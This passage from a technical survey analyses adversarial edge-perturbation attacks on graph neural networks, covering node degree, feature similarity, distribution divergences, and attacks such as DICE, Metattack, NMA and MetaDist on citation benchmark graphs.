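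Low degree matters even more at the target. Fang and colleagues analyse a one-layer GCN in which the target $u$ and its existing neighbours share a class and each of those neighbours has the average degree $\bar{d}$. Dividing the new neighbour's contribution by that of the existing ones gives

$$\frac{1}{d_u+1}\sqrt{\frac{\bar{d}+1}{d_v+2}}$$

Raising the target's degree from 1 to 9 cuts the new neighbour's relative influence to a fifth, while the same increase in the new neighbour's own degree only about halves it.

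Experiments confirm that high-degree targets are harder to attack. Zügner and colleagues found this pattern in a study of added edges, as did Zang and colleagues. *Cluster Attack* (2021), which injects fake nodes and queries the victim model, found it too. It conjectures that one new neighbour has less effect on a node that already has many. Fang and colleagues' formula supports this explanation for a simplified model.

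The preference for hubs in RWCS and SepAttack is consistent with this, because those methods choose whose features to change, not which edges to add. In a GCN, a node's influence on each neighbour falls roughly as one over the square root of its degree. A hub with $d$ neighbours has that influence on all of them, so its total influence grows roughly as $\sqrt{d}$. Adding an edge to a hub gives it only one more neighbour, and its influence on that neighbour is small. This difference follows from the GCN's formula and fits the experiments on both kinds of attack.

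The advantage of low-degree neighbours should depend on how the victim model scales neighbours' contributions. If it takes a plain average, each of node $u$'s neighbours has a weight of $1/(d_u+1)$, whatever its own degree. A low-degree neighbour would then have no advantage in the first round, but a low-degree target would be as vulnerable as before. This prediction still needs to be tested, and Hussain and colleagues leave other kinds of scaling to future work.

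Results on GAT, which learns how much weight to give each neighbour, are only weak evidence about the role of degree. On Cora, Fang and colleagues' strongest attack flipped 97% of targets on a GCN but 66% on a GAT. Nettack's success rate fell less, from 90% to 74%. But the largest fall, from 90% to 55%, was for FGA, which has no explicit degree rule. The drop may therefore have more to do with the surrogate model than with the degrees of the chosen nodes.

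The trend can reverse for a different victim model. SVD-GCN is a defence that keeps only the main patterns in the adjacency matrix. According to *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* (2023), the strongest attacks on it connect nodes of very high degree. The paper suggests that this is because high-degree nodes dominate the patterns SVD-GCN keeps, so the defence would probably remove an edge between low-degree nodes before the model could use it. Centrality does not identify the harmful edges for DeepWalk, which has no GCN-style averaging.

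Preferring low-degree neighbours helps an attacker only if the graph has enough low-degree nodes. On the dense Polblogs graph, Zhu, Shan and colleagues found that Nettack mainly increased the number of neighbours that the target shared with other nodes. They attribute this to a shortage of suitable low-degree nodes, but did not test that explanation separately. The result seems to contradict Structack's rule of connecting distant nodes, which worked especially well on the same graph. The two are compatible if Nettack connects its target to several members of one distant community. The first new edge would then connect two distant nodes, and each later edge would connect the target to a node that may already be linked to the target's new neighbours.

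## Comparing node features with Jaccard and cosine similarity

Structack uses distance in the graph as a stand-in for class because its attacker sees only edges. An attacker who also sees node features can compare two nodes directly. If nodes with similar features tend to share a class, the least similar pairs are good candidates for new edges. This criterion requires no labels, model or queries, so an attacker who sees only the graph's structure and node features can use it.

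### The two measures

For binary features, such as the words in a citation graph, the usual measure is Jaccard similarity. It divides the number of features that two nodes share by the number that at least one of them has:

$$J_{uv} = \frac{M_{11}}{M_{01}+M_{10}+M_{11}}$$

Here $M_{11}$ counts the features present in both $u$ and $v$, $M_{10}$ those present only in $u$, and $M_{01}$ those present only in $v$. The formula ignores features that both nodes lack, which matters when most features are absent. Two papers that each contain 20 words from Cora's 1,433-word vocabulary have the same value for 97% of their features even if they share no words.

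Jaccard similarity doesn't apply directly to continuous features such as word frequencies. Researchers then usually switch to cosine similarity, as *Mitigating the Structural Bias in Graph Adversarial Defenses* (2025) does, and as *GANI* (2022), a study of node injection, does for Cora-ML and PubMed. Cosine similarity measures the angle between two feature vectors:

$$\cos(x_u, x_v) = \frac{x_u \cdot x_v}{\lVert x_u \rVert\,\lVert x_v \rVert}$$

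On binary features, cosine similarity equals $M_{11}/\sqrt{n_u n_v}$, where $n_u$ and $n_v$ are the numbers of features each node has. Jaccard and cosine similarity can rank pairs differently when $n_u$ and $n_v$ differ, but both are zero for the same pairs. The two measures are therefore nearly interchangeable on binary data for an attacker looking for the least similar nodes.

Jaccard similarity is undefined if neither node has any features, and cosine similarity is undefined if either node has none. Neither measure can compare nodes in Polblogs, which has no node features, so *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Graphs* leaves a Jaccard-based defence out of its Polblogs tests. Some experiments give each Polblogs node one unique feature so that a GCN can run, but then every pair of nodes has a similarity of zero.

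Cosine similarity has two further weaknesses on continuous data. It ignores the length of the vectors, so two accounts with the same spending pattern get a score of 1 even if one spends a hundred times as much. It also depends on the features' units, so a feature like income dominates one like age unless the attacker rescales them first.

### Ties in the worked example

Node 4 in the eight-node graph has the words b and c. The table gives its similarity to each candidate. Nodes 5, 6 and 7 hold only second-class words, and the last column shows their combined weight in node 4's average after two rounds if the attacker adds the edge. This weight is 0.06 before the attack.

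| New neighbour | Words | Jaccard | Cosine | Weight of nodes 5, 6 and 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | a, b | 1/3 | 1/2 | 0.05 |
| 3 | a, c | 1/3 | 1/2 | 0.05 |
| 5 | d, e, f | 0 | 0 | 0.28 |
| 6 | d, e | 0 | 0 | 0.37 |
| 7 | d, f | 0 | 0 | 0.37 |
| 8 | c, e | 1/3 | 1/2 | 0.14 |

Structack would have chosen node 8 for its low degree. Either measure improves on this choice by ruling out node 8, which shares the word c with node 4. But nodes 5, 6 and 7 all score zero, so neither measure can distinguish them, even though an edge to node 5 would do less harm than an edge to node 6 or 7.

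Ties at zero similarity are common in sparse data. Suppose every Cora paper had 20 words chosen at random from the vocabulary. Two papers would then share no words about 75% of the time, leaving a target with nearly 1,900 possible neighbours tied at zero. Real papers use some words much more often than others, which reduces the number of ties, but probably still leaves far more than a budget of five edges could cover. Continuous features don't always break these ties, since two word-frequency vectors with no words in common also have a cosine of exactly zero.

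The attacker therefore needs a second criterion. Degree is an obvious choice because it takes almost no computation, and in the example it correctly ranks nodes 6 and 7 above node 5. Fang and colleagues give some support for combining degree with similarity. They show that when two possible neighbours have the same degree, the less similar one has more influence on the target in a one-layer GCN. Their proof replaces each node's features with the average for its class, so it compares classes and uses similarity as a sign of class. It can't help the attacker choose among several nodes that all belong to the wrong class.

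### Why attacks connect different classes

A GCN averages a node's features with those of its neighbours, so a neighbour from another class pulls the average towards that class. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples on Graph Data*, found this pattern in the changes that existing attacks made. In one case, Nettack attacked a node with three neighbours by deleting the edge to one with a Jaccard similarity of 0.113 and adding edges to two nodes with a similarity of zero. A similarity of 0.113 is higher than it sounds, since two 20-word papers that share four words would have about the same value.

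For another target, only edges that the attack had added had a similarity of zero. Such edges appear to have caused much of the damage, since deleting all of them from the graph and retraining corrected the predictions for most of the attacked nodes.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *What Does the Gradient Tell When Attacking the Graph Structure*, explain why gradient-based attacks add edges between classes more often than they delete edges within them. They use a simple model in which a node's prediction depends only on its neighbours' classes. A target has $n_1$ neighbours of its own class and $n_2$ of another, with $n_1 > n_2$, so the model's confidence in the correct class is $n_1/(n_1+n_2)$. The attacker can change edge weights by a small amount $\delta$. Strengthening a new edge to the other class and weakening an existing edge to the target's own class give, respectively,

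$$\frac{n_1}{n_1+n_2+\delta} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{n_1-\delta}{n_1+n_2-\delta}$$

For very small $\delta$, confidence falls at a rate of $n_1/(n_1+n_2)^2$ for the addition and $n_2/(n_1+n_2)^2$ for the deletion. The addition has the larger gradient because $n_1$ is larger than $n_2$. If all the target's neighbours share its class, weakening one of those edges has no effect, because the remaining neighbours are still all of that class.

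If the target has four neighbours of its own class and one of the other, confidence starts at 0.80. Adding an edge to the other class lowers it to 0.67, while deleting an edge within the class lowers it only to 0.75. The two changes have the same effect when the target has just one more neighbour of its own class than of the other.

Liu and colleagues conclude that on an idealised graph, a gradient-based attacker's best strategy is always to add edges between classes. This doesn't hold strictly on real graphs, where node features and degrees also matter, and they expect only a strong tendency there. Metattack's changes to Cora-ML fit this weaker claim, since most of them added edges between classes.

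The homophily ratio, the share of edges that join nodes of the same class, also fell in their experiments. On Cora, it dropped from 0.744 to 0.702 after their own attack changed 5% of the edges. By the paper's formula, changing that many edges could lower the ratio only to about 0.709, so the reported values cannot be exact. But the size of the drop suggests that nearly all the changes added edges between classes.

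### DICE and the value of knowing the classes

Feature similarity is only a substitute for class, so an attacker who knows the classes doesn't need it. DICE, short for "delete internally, connect externally", is the simplest attack of this kind. DeepRobust, a software library of attacks and defences, implements it as follows:

1. Choose at random whether to add or delete an edge.
2. For a deletion, pick a random edge between two nodes of the same class.
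3. For an addition, pick a random unconnected pair from different classes.
4. Repeat until the budget runs out.

DICE needs the true class of every node, including those the victim has to predict, which is more than a grey-box attacker knows. Despite this advantage, it does little damage. The table gives the GCN's accuracy (%) in Liu and colleagues' poisoning experiments with a 5% budget. SMMP is their gradient-based attack.

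| | Cora | Cora-ML | Citeseer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 81.7 | 84.0 | 69.9 |
| Random | 81.2 | 82.8 | 67.8 |
| DICE | 80.9 | 82.5 | 69.0 |
| Metattack | 75.8 | 76.2 | 60.4 |
| SMMP | 68.7 | 68.2 | 55.7 |

DICE was barely stronger than random changes on two graphs and weaker on Citeseer. *Dealing with the unevenness* (Zhan and Pei, 2022) reports somewhat better results for DICE on Cora, where it lowered accuracy by 1.0 point more than random additions at a 5% budget and by 3.6 points more at 25%.

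One reason for the small gap is that most random additions already connect different classes. If Cora's classes were equally large, about 217 of the 253 random additions in a 5% budget would do so. DICE would make only about 127 such additions if it added and deleted edges equally often. Its other changes would be deletions within a class, which usually do less harm.

The position of the edges matters too. In Zhan and Pei's experiments on Cora, 10% of the nodes were training nodes, but more than 99% of Metattack's changes at a 5% budget involved at least one of them, compared with 18% of random additions. When Zhan and Pei prevented Metattack from changing any edge of a training node, the GCN's accuracy was 81.0%, compared with 76.0% under the normal attack and 82.3% under random additions. Most of Metattack's advantage over random choice therefore came from changing edges at training nodes.

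*Black-box Gradient Attack on Graph Neural Networks* (Zhan and Pei, 2021), an earlier version of this work, tested how the position of changes affects DICE. One variant of DICE made changes anywhere in the graph, and the other made all of them at training nodes. The two performed similarly at low budgets, but at a budget of 50% the second produced a misclassification rate 56% higher than the first. Feature similarity can identify a harmful pair but, like DICE, contains no information about which nodes the victim will train on.

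### Evidence for using the features

Most evidence that dissimilar features help an attacker comes from examining the edges that gradient-based attacks change. This evidence shows that harmful changes often involve pairs of nodes with low similarity, but it does not show how much damage an attacker could do by ranking pairs on similarity alone.

SMMP partly tests whether nodes' original features help an attacker. Liu and colleagues argue that a GCN is a poor surrogate model because repeated averaging makes nodes look more alike, which hides the differences an attacker looks for. Their surrogate passes each node's original features through the model alongside the averaged ones. The resulting attack lowered the GCN's accuracy by 5.8 points more than the next best attack on Cora-ML, but by only 0.1 points more on Citeseer. The surrogate also rescales the averaged features to increase the differences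 between nodes, so the original features may not account for the whole improvement.

*AGSOA* (Chen and Zhou, 2024) adds a similarity step to a gradient-based attack. After the gradient stage, the attacker adjusts the target's edges based on how much the nodes' features differ and on a second similarity score that also accounts for their degrees. On Cora, this raised the misclassification rate by 4.6 points more than random adjustments did. The stated purpose is to make the target unlike its neighbours, but the procedure selects the nodes most similar to the target and flips their connections to it, adding an edge where there is none and deleting it where there is one. The result suggests that features are useful for choosing edges, but it doesn't show whether an attacker should prefer similar or dissimilar nodes.

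### Heterophilous graphs

The case for dissimilar neighbours depends on homophily. *How does Heterophily Impact the Robustness of Graph Neural Networks?* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2021) analyses what happens without it. The paper studies an evasion attack on a two-layer linear GNN that takes plain averages. Each node's features combine a class signal with a constant background, and all nodes near the target have the same degree. In this setting, only changes that reduce homophily are harmful on a homophilous graph.

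On a heterophilous graph, the answer depends on the degree $d$ of the target and the degree $d_a$ of the node at the other end of the changed edge. With $C$ classes, changes that reduce homophily are still the harmful ones if $d \le C-2$, or if

$$d_a < \frac{(d+2)(C-1)}{d-C+2}$$

When both degrees are above these limits and homophily is low enough, the attacker should instead connect the target to nodes of its own class. With five classes and a target of degree 10, this requires the other node to have a degree of at least 7. If that node's degree is 20, homophily is low enough when fewer than about 8% of each node's neighbours share its class.

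A high-degree node mostly passes on what it has gathered from its neighbours, and in a strongly heterophilous graph, few of those neighbours share its class. A hub of the target's own class therefore brings in mainly evidence for other classes, while a hub of a different class brings in more evidence for the target's class. A low-degree node passes on more of its own features, so the usual rule still applies.

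Zhu, Ai and colleagues (2024), in *Universally Robust Graph Neural Networks by Preserving Neighbor Similarity*, found that attacks on the Squirrel graph lowered accuracy while raising the homophily ratio. On the Chameleon graph, they found that the cosine similarities of nodes joined by edges that Metattack and MinMax added had nearly the same distribution as those of nodes joined by original edges. Many of Chameleon's original edges join dissimilar nodes, so low similarity doesn't show that an edge is harmful.

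The distributions separated clearly when Zhu, Ai and colleagues compared the nodes' neighbourhoods instead. They replaced each node's features with the sum of its neighbours' features, $AX$, or the sum over two-step routes, $A^2X$. The added edges then had a much lower average similarity than the original ones. After five or ten steps the distributions overlapped again, because repeated averaging had made all the nodes' features similar.

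Zhu, Ai and colleagues also offer a theorem to explain this result, but it gives only weak support because it describes how the attack's loss changes when a training step updates the model's weights, not when the attacker adds an edge. The comparison on Chameleon is better evidence.

Neighbourhood similarity can also break ties between candidates on a homophilous graph. In the example, node 4's only neighbour is node 1, so its neighbourhood contains the words a, b and c. The cosine similarity between this neighbourhood and node 5's is 0.60, because node 5 is also connected to node 1. The similarity is zero for the neighbourhoods of nodes 6, 7 and 8. Only nodes 6 and 7 have zero similarity to node 4 in both their own features and their neighbours' features, and they are also the candidates that would do the most harm.

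### Similarity as a constraint

Edges between very dissimilar nodes are easy for a defender to find and remove, so some attackers set a minimum similarity for new edges. Zhan and Pei's black-box gradient attack (BBGA) does not add edges between nodes with a Jaccard similarity below 0.01. The attacker sees the edges and features but no labels, so BBGA first clusters the nodes and treats the clusters as classes. It then trains surrogate models on five different parts of the graph and repeatedly makes the permitted change with the highest combined gradient score.

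In practice, a Jaccard threshold of 0.01 bans only pairs of papers with no words in common, because two papers that share a single word pass as long as they have no more than 100 distinct words between them. An attacker ranking by dissimilarity would choose these banned pairs first. For node 4, the threshold rules out nodes 5, 6 and 7 and leaves node 8 as the best option, which reduces the attacker's possible gain in second-class weight by about three quarters.

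It is harder to determine how much the threshold weakens the attack on real graphs, because Zhan and Pei's ablations remove other parts of BBGA but keep the threshold. Their other experiments allow an indirect comparison. The table gives the GCN's misclassification rate (%) on Cora with a budget of 20% of the edges.

| Attack | Threshold | Misclassified |
|---|---|---|
| Random | no | 21.5 |
| Random | yes | 21.3 |
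| Metattack, victim trains on the expected nodes | no | 44.1 |
| Metattack, victim trains on other nodes | no | 19.5 |
| Metattack with clusters as labels | yes | 22.6 |
| BBGA | yes | 23.9 |

The threshold made almost no difference to random additions. Metattack's misclassification rate fell by about half when the attacker had no labels and had to respect the threshold. It fell even further without the threshold when the victim trained on different nodes, so most of the drop probably comes from not knowing the training set. The threshold could weaken the attack much more when the attacker does know the training set, but these results don't measure that effect.

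An attacker with less information needs a larger budget to do similar damage. BBGA needed a budget of 20% to reach a misclassification rate of 23.9% on Cora, while Metattack with full training labels reached 24.0% with a budget of 5%.

Another kind of constraint penalises low similarity without banning any particular pair. HAO, an addition to node-injection attacks, encourages each node to stay similar to the average of its neighbours. *Query-Based and Unnoticeable Graph Injection Attack from Neighborhood Perspective* (2025) measured this with cosine similarity. The injection attack TDGIA shifted the distribution of similarities well away from the original graph's, and adding HAO reduced the shift. HAO worked less well on discrete features than on continuous ones.

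Liu and colleagues measure more directly how much a constraint weakens an attack, although theirs limits the fall in homophily and doesn't use features. They ran SMMP with and without a penalty that aims to keep the homophily ratio within 1% of its original value. The penalty is not a strict limit, and on Cora the ratio still fell by 2.3%, compared with 5.6% without it. With the penalty, the GCN's accuracy dropped by 8.8 points instead of 13.0 on Cora, and by 8.5 instead of 14.2 on Citeseer. Across three victim models on these two graphs, the attack with the penalty did 60% to 73% as much damage as the attack without it.

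## Comparing distributions with KL, Jensen-Shannon and Wasserstein measures

Node 4 shares no words with nodes 5, 6 or 7, so Jaccard and cosine similarity rank them equally as new neighbours for it. An attacker with a surrogate model can break the tie by comparing the class probabilities that the model predicts for each node. These probabilities form a distribution, which is a list of non-negative numbers that add up to 1. There are several ways to measure how far apart two distributions are. Some attacks compare the distributions for the nodes at the two ends of a possible edge, while others compare the distributions for the same node before and after a change to the graph.

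### Where the distributions come from

Class probabilities are only one option, and each option requires different knowledge.

| Distribution | How the attacker gets it | Attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted class probabilities | train a surrogate model, or read the victim's outputs | grey-box or query |
| Class mix among a node's neighbours | count the neighbours' labels, using predictions where labels are missing | grey-box |
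| Feature mix of a node or its neighbourhood | count each feature and divide by the total | structure-and-features |
| Normalised embedding | convert the embedding into positive numbers that add up to 1 | depends on the embedding |

DeepWalk embeddings need only the edges, while those from an ordinary GCN also need features and training labels.

### The four measures

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how poorly a distribution $q$ describes another distribution $p$:

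$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_i p_i \ln\frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

A class with $p_i = 0$ adds nothing to the divergence, but a class with $p_i > 0$ and $q_i = 0$ makes it infinite. Swapping the two distributions generally changes the value, and the swapped form, $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$, is called reverse KL.

The Jensen-Shannon divergence avoids infinite values by comparing both distributions with their average, $m = (p+q)/2$:

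$$\mathrm{JS}(p,q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,m) + \tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,m)$$

Some authors take the square root of this quantity, so values from different papers may not be comparable.

The Wasserstein-1 distance treats probability as material that has to be moved from one class to another. If $D_{ij}$ is the distance between classes $i$ and $j$, and $T_{ij}$ is the amount moved from $i$ to $j$, the distance is the cost of the cheapest plan that turns $p$ into $q$:

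$$W_1(p,q) = \min_{T \ge 0} \sum_{i,j} T_{ij} D_{ij}, \qquad \sum_j T_{ij} = p_i, \quad \sum_i T_{ij} = q_j$$

| Measure | Symmetric | Zero probabilities | Time for $C$ classes grows with |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL | no | infinite if $q_i=0$ and $p_i>0$ | $C$ |
| Reverse KL | no | infinite if $p_i=0$ and $q_i>0$ | $C$ |
| Jensen-Shannon | yes | finite, at most $\ln 2$ (0.693) | $C$ |
| Wasserstein-1 | yes, if $D$ is | finite | roughly $C^3$, or $C$ if the classes lie in order along a line |

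Softmax never produces an exact zero, so KL is finite on predicted probabilities, though it can be very large. Computation time is negligible for one pair of nodes with seven classes, but it matters when an attacker scores millions of pairs or uses Wasserstein distance on a vocabulary of more than a thousand words.

Suppose a target has class probabilities $p = (0.9, 0.1)$, and the attacker is considering two new neighbours, one with the opposite prediction and one that is undecided. The distance between the classes is 1.

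| Measure | Against (0.1, 0.9) | Against (0.5, 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| KL | 1.758 | 0.368 |
| Reverse KL | 1.758 | 0.511 |
| Jensen-Shannon | 0.368 | 0.102 |
| Wasserstein-1 | 0.8 | 0.4 |

All four measures are largest for the neighbour with the opposite prediction. With two classes, each measure grows as $q$ moves away from $p$ in one direction, so if the target is more confident in its class than every candidate is, all four rank the candidates in the same order. The choice of measure can change the ranking when there are more classes, or when the attacker combines the measure with something else, such as degree.

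In a three-class example, a target node has the class distribution $(1,0,0)$ and its two neighbours have $(0,1,0)$ and $(0,0,1)$. KL divergence from the target is infinite for both neighbours and Jensen-Shannon divergence is $\ln 2$ for both, so neither distinguishes the neighbours. If the second and third classes lie at distances 1 and 3 from the first, Wasserstein distance does distinguish them, with values of 1 and 3.

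The attacker has to supply the distances between classes, and the topics of a citation graph have no obvious ones. The attacker could use the distance between the average features of each class, but if all classes are equally far apart, the tie returns. The more distant class may not be the better choice either. To change a prediction, the attacker only has to push one wrong class above the right one, and the easiest may be a close one that the model already ranks second.

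The scores also depend on which distributions the attacker compares. In the eight-node graph, node 4 has the words b and c, each with a share of 1/2 in its word mix. Every candidate lacks at least one of these words, so KL from node 4 is infinite for all six and cannot rank them. Jensen-Shannon gives 0.35 for nodes 2, 3 and 8 and 0.69 for nodes 5, 6 and 7, the same ties as Jaccard similarity. Comparing the class mixes of the nodes' neighbours produces a different tie. Node 4's only neighbour belongs to the first class, while nodes 6, 7 and 8 have only second-class neighbours, so Jensen-Shannon gives 0.69 for all three. Node 5 scores 0.29 because some of its neighbours have first-class words.

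Most embeddings contain negative numbers, so an attacker might apply softmax to compare them as distributions, but the result then depends on the embeddings' scale. For the embeddings (1, 0) and (0, 1), the Jensen-Shannon divergence after softmax is 0.11. Multiplying both embeddings by ten raises it to 0.69, although their cosine similarity is zero in both cases.

### Entropy distance and the noise of an edge

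Fang and colleagues score each possible new edge by the "noise" it would bring into the target's average. They train a GCN as a surrogate and compare the class probabilities $p_u$ of the target with those of the new neighbour, $p_v$. Their entropy distance is a cross-entropy, which equals KL plus a term that depends only on the target:

$$\mathrm{DIS}(u,v) = -\sum_c p_{u,c} \ln p_{v,c} = \mathrm{KL}(p_u\,\|\,p_v) + H(p_u)$$

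Here $H(p_u) = -\sum_c p_{u,c}\ln p_{u,c}$ is the entropy of the target's prediction, which is higher when the model is less certain. The noise score divides this distance by the square root of the neighbour's degree plus 2, following the GCN's scaling:

$$\mathrm{noise}(u,v) = \frac{\mathrm{DIS}(u,v)}{\sqrt{d_v+2}}$$

The formula leaves out the target's own degree because it is the same for every candidate. According to Fang and colleagues, *Cross Entropy Attack on Deep Graph Infomax* (2020) had already used cross-entropy to decide which nodes to connect or disconnect.

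A toy model shows how the score works on the eight-node graph. Each node starts with the share of its words that belong to each class. Two rounds of GCN averaging, followed by rescaling so that the values add up to 1, turn these shares into class probabilities. Before the attack, node 4's probabilities are (0.92, 0.08). The last column gives its probability for the second class after the attacker adds the edge.

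| New neighbour | Its class probabilities | Entropy distance | Noise | Node 4, second class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 or 3 | (0.94, 0.06) | 0.28 | 0.14 | 0.06 |
| 5 | (0.29, 0.71) | 1.16 | 0.48 | 0.35 |
| 6 or 7 | (0.10, 0.90) | 2.14 | 1.07 | 0.41 |
| 8 | (0.30, 0.70) | 1.14 | 0.66 | 0.27 |

The noise score correctly puts nodes 6 and 7 first, but it ranks node 8 above node 5, although node 5 would do more harm. The degree factor penalises node 5 for having four neighbours, even though node 5 would also pass on evidence from nodes 6 and 7.

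The entropy term causes another problem. Since $H(p_u)$ is the same for every candidate, it does not affect a ranking by entropy distance alone, but it does once the attacker divides by a factor that depends on degree. For an uncertain target at (0.6, 0.4), a neighbour with the same probabilities and a degree of 1 has a noise score of 0.39. A neighbour at (0.4, 0.6) with a degree of 4 scores only 0.31, although it leans towards the other class. With KL in place of the entropy distance, the scores would be 0 and 0.03. The problem is smaller for confident targets, whose entropy is close to zero. Fang and colleagues did not compare their score with plain KL.

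### From scores to edges

Fang and colleagues use the noise score in three attacks, all of which only add edges. NGA, the simplest, scores every possible neighbour once and connects the target to the highest-scoring ones until the budget runs out.

NMA uses noise only to make a shortlist. With a budget of $\Delta$ edges, it keeps the $5\Delta$ candidates with the highest scores and tests each one on the surrogate. It adds the edge that most reduces the probability of the target's true class, then retests the remaining candidates on the altered graph.

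NMAB also tests combinations of edges. It starts with a shortlist of $10\Delta$ edges, tests each one separately, and stores the $3\Delta$ best edges and the ten best attacks found so far. In each round, it extends every stored attack with every stored edge and keeps the ten best results.

For a Cora target with four neighbours and a budget of four, NMA tests about 80 additions and NMAB about 400. Nettack would test up to 9,900.

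NMAB relies on the idea that good long attacks contain good short ones. Fang and colleagues checked this on one Cora node. Changing the best single edge lowered the true-class probability by 0.325, the best pair by 0.446 and the best three edges by 0.474. Each larger attack contained the smaller ones, so a greedy attacker would have found all three. The example supports building on good short attacks, but it doesn't show that NMAB's wider search is necessary.

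The main experiment was an evasion attack on 1,000 random test nodes per graph, with a budget equal to each target's degree. The table gives the percentage of targets flipped on a GCN, averaged over five data splits, and the time per target.

| Attack | Cora | Citeseer | PubMed | Seconds, Cora | Seconds, PubMed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nettack, edges only | 90.4 | 83.4 | 96.8 | 0.88 | 30.9 |
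| FGA | 90.3 | 88.4 | 97.7 | 0.10 | 18.0 |
| SGA | 85.4 | 66.9 | 96.0 | 0.02 | 0.29 |
| NGA | 74.7 | 62.2 | 90.7 | 0.004 | 0.01 |
| NMA | 93.6 | 93.4 | 98.0 | 0.24 | 1.4 |
| NMAB | 96.8 | 95.3 | 98.4 | 1.2 | 7.3 |

Noise alone is fast to compute but is a fairly weak criterion. NGA flipped fewer targets than any other attack on all three graphs, while testing a short list of the same candidates on the surrogate added 7 to 31 points. The score therefore helps find a group of promising neighbours but is poor at choosing among them. NGA also does not update its scores after adding an edge, which probably accounts for part of the gap.

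NMAB's lead over Nettack depends on the victim model. On Cora and PubMed, Nettack flipped more targets than NMAB when the victim was a linear GNN or a GAT. Nettack uses a linear surrogate and NMAB uses a GCN, so each attack had an advantage against the kind of model it had trained on.

### Entropy, Euclidean and cosine distance

Fang and colleagues also replaced the entropy distance with Euclidean and cosine distance and left the rest of each attack unchanged. The table shows the percentage of targets flipped on a GCN.

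| Graph | Attack | Euclidean | Cosine | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | NGA | 67.9 | 77.8 | 78.1 |
| Cora | NMA | 86.5 | 86.9 | 94.8 |
| Cora | NMAB | 94.6 | 90.6 | 97.5 |
| Citeseer | NGA | 45.1 | 66.6 | 64.7 |
| Citeseer | NMA | 80.7 | 82.1 | 91.4 |
| Citeseer | NMAB | 91.7 | 86.8 | 93.6 |
| PubMed | NGA | 72.1 | 74.9 | 87.9 |
| PubMed | NMA | 89.4 | 90.1 | 97.6 |
| PubMed | NMAB | 93.1 | 91.3 | 97.8 |

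Entropy distance was best in eight of the nine rows. Some of the differences are too small to mean much, since NGA with entropy distance flipped 78.1% of Cora targets here but 74.7% in the main experiment. The differences of 7 to 9 points for NMA are more convincing.

Entropy distance probably does better because it can distinguish between nodes that all belong to the wrong class. Suppose the model is nearly certain of the target's class, and gives that class a probability of 0.01 at one candidate and 0.0001 at another. Both candidates are at a cosine distance of almost 1 from the target, so their ranking under cosine distance depends almost entirely on the degree factor. Their entropy distances are about 4.6 and 9.2, so the second candidate scores higher under entropy distance unless its degree plus 2 is at least about four times the first's.

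All three distances in this test compare predicted class probabilities, so the results don't show whether entropy distance beats cosine or Jaccard similarity between the nodes' original features, which an attacker can calculate without labels. The experiment also didn't test entropy distance without the degree factor, so it doesn't separate the effects of the two parts of the noise score.

### The neighbours that noise selects

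NMA almost never chose neighbours from the target's class. The table splits the chosen neighbours into those from the class the model ranks second for the target and those from any other class, and gives the model's average confidence in their predicted class.

| | Target's class | Second-ranked class | Other classes | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 0% | 31% | 69% | 99.9% |
| Citeseer | 1% | 34% | 66% | 74.6% |
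| PubMed | 0% | 89% | 11% | 99.6% |

To save computation, SGA considers only the second-ranked class. Fang and colleagues conclude that this class is not always the best choice, since most of the neighbours NMA chose on Cora and Citeseer came from other classes. But if Cora's six wrong classes were equally large, a random choice among their nodes would hit the second-ranked class about 17% of the time, and NMA chose it nearly twice as often. On PubMed, which has only two wrong classes, NMA chose the second-ranked one 89% of the time. SGA's rule is therefore a useful guide, but it excludes many good candidates.

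NMA can choose only from the top of the noise ranking, so the chosen nodes' classes and high confidence, like their low degrees, partly reflect the score. Fang and colleagues also don't report the average confidence for the whole graph, so it is hard to judge whether 74.6% on Citeseer is high.

### Reverse KL as an attack loss

*Surrogate as Teacher* (Peng and Xu, 2026) presents MetaDist, a global grey-box poisoning attack in the style of Metattack. MetaDist uses a divergence to compare two models' predictions for the same node, rather than the two ends of an edge, and looks for edge changes that would increase that divergence.

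The attack uses two surrogates, a teacher trained on the clean graph and a student trained on the altered one. For node $i$, $p_{i,c}$ is the teacher's probability for class $c$, and $q_{i,c}$ is the student's. The attacker tries to increase the average reverse KL over the unlabelled nodes $V_U$:

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{|V_U|}\sum_{i \in V_U}\sum_c q_{i,c}\ln\frac{q_{i,c}}{p_{i,c}}$$

Each round has four steps:

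1. Train the student on the current graph.
2. Update the teacher with a single training step, using the student's gradient.
3. Calculate the loss, and its gradient with respect to every possible edge change, taking the student's training into account.
4. Make the one addition or deletion that should increase the loss the most.

The second step keeps the teacher relevant as the graph changes. A teacher that never adapts gives unreliable predictions on a heavily altered graph, but retraining it completely would make it identical to the student, and the divergence between them would be zero.

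Peng and Xu justify reverse KL by looking at which nodes dominate the gradient. The gradient for an edge is a sum over all nodes. Each node's term multiplies the sensitivity of the loss to the node's class scores by the sensitivity of those scores to the edge. Only the first factor depends on the choice of loss. The table compares the sum of this factor's absolute values over the classes, for a node in a two-class problem where the teacher gives the correct class a probability of 0.99. The earlier attack GraD uses the negative probability loss, $-q$, where $q$ is the student's probability for the correct class.

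| Student's probability for the correct class | Cross-entropy | KL | Negative probability | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.02 | 0 | 0.02 | 0 |
| 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.43 |
| 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.50 | 2.30 |
| 0.10 | 1.80 | 1.78 | 0.18 | 1.22 |
| 0.01 | 1.98 | 1.96 | 0.02 | 0.18 |

KL puts the most weight on nodes that the student already misclassifies with high confidence, which is the same weakness Geisler and colleagues found in cross-entropy. Negative probability and reverse KL put the most weight on uncertain nodes.

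With two classes, the reverse KL column follows a simple formula:

$$2q(1-q)\,\left|\ln\frac{q}{1-q} - \ln\frac{p}{1-p}\right|$$

The gradient for negative probability is $2q(1-q)$. Reverse KL multiplies this by the gap between the student's and the teacher's log-odds, which grows as the student moves away from the teacher. The peak therefore shifts to a probability of about 0.4, on the wrong side of the decision boundary. A node at 0.10 gets nearly three times as much weight as one at 0.90. Compared with negative probability, reverse KL puts more weight on making existing errors more confident.

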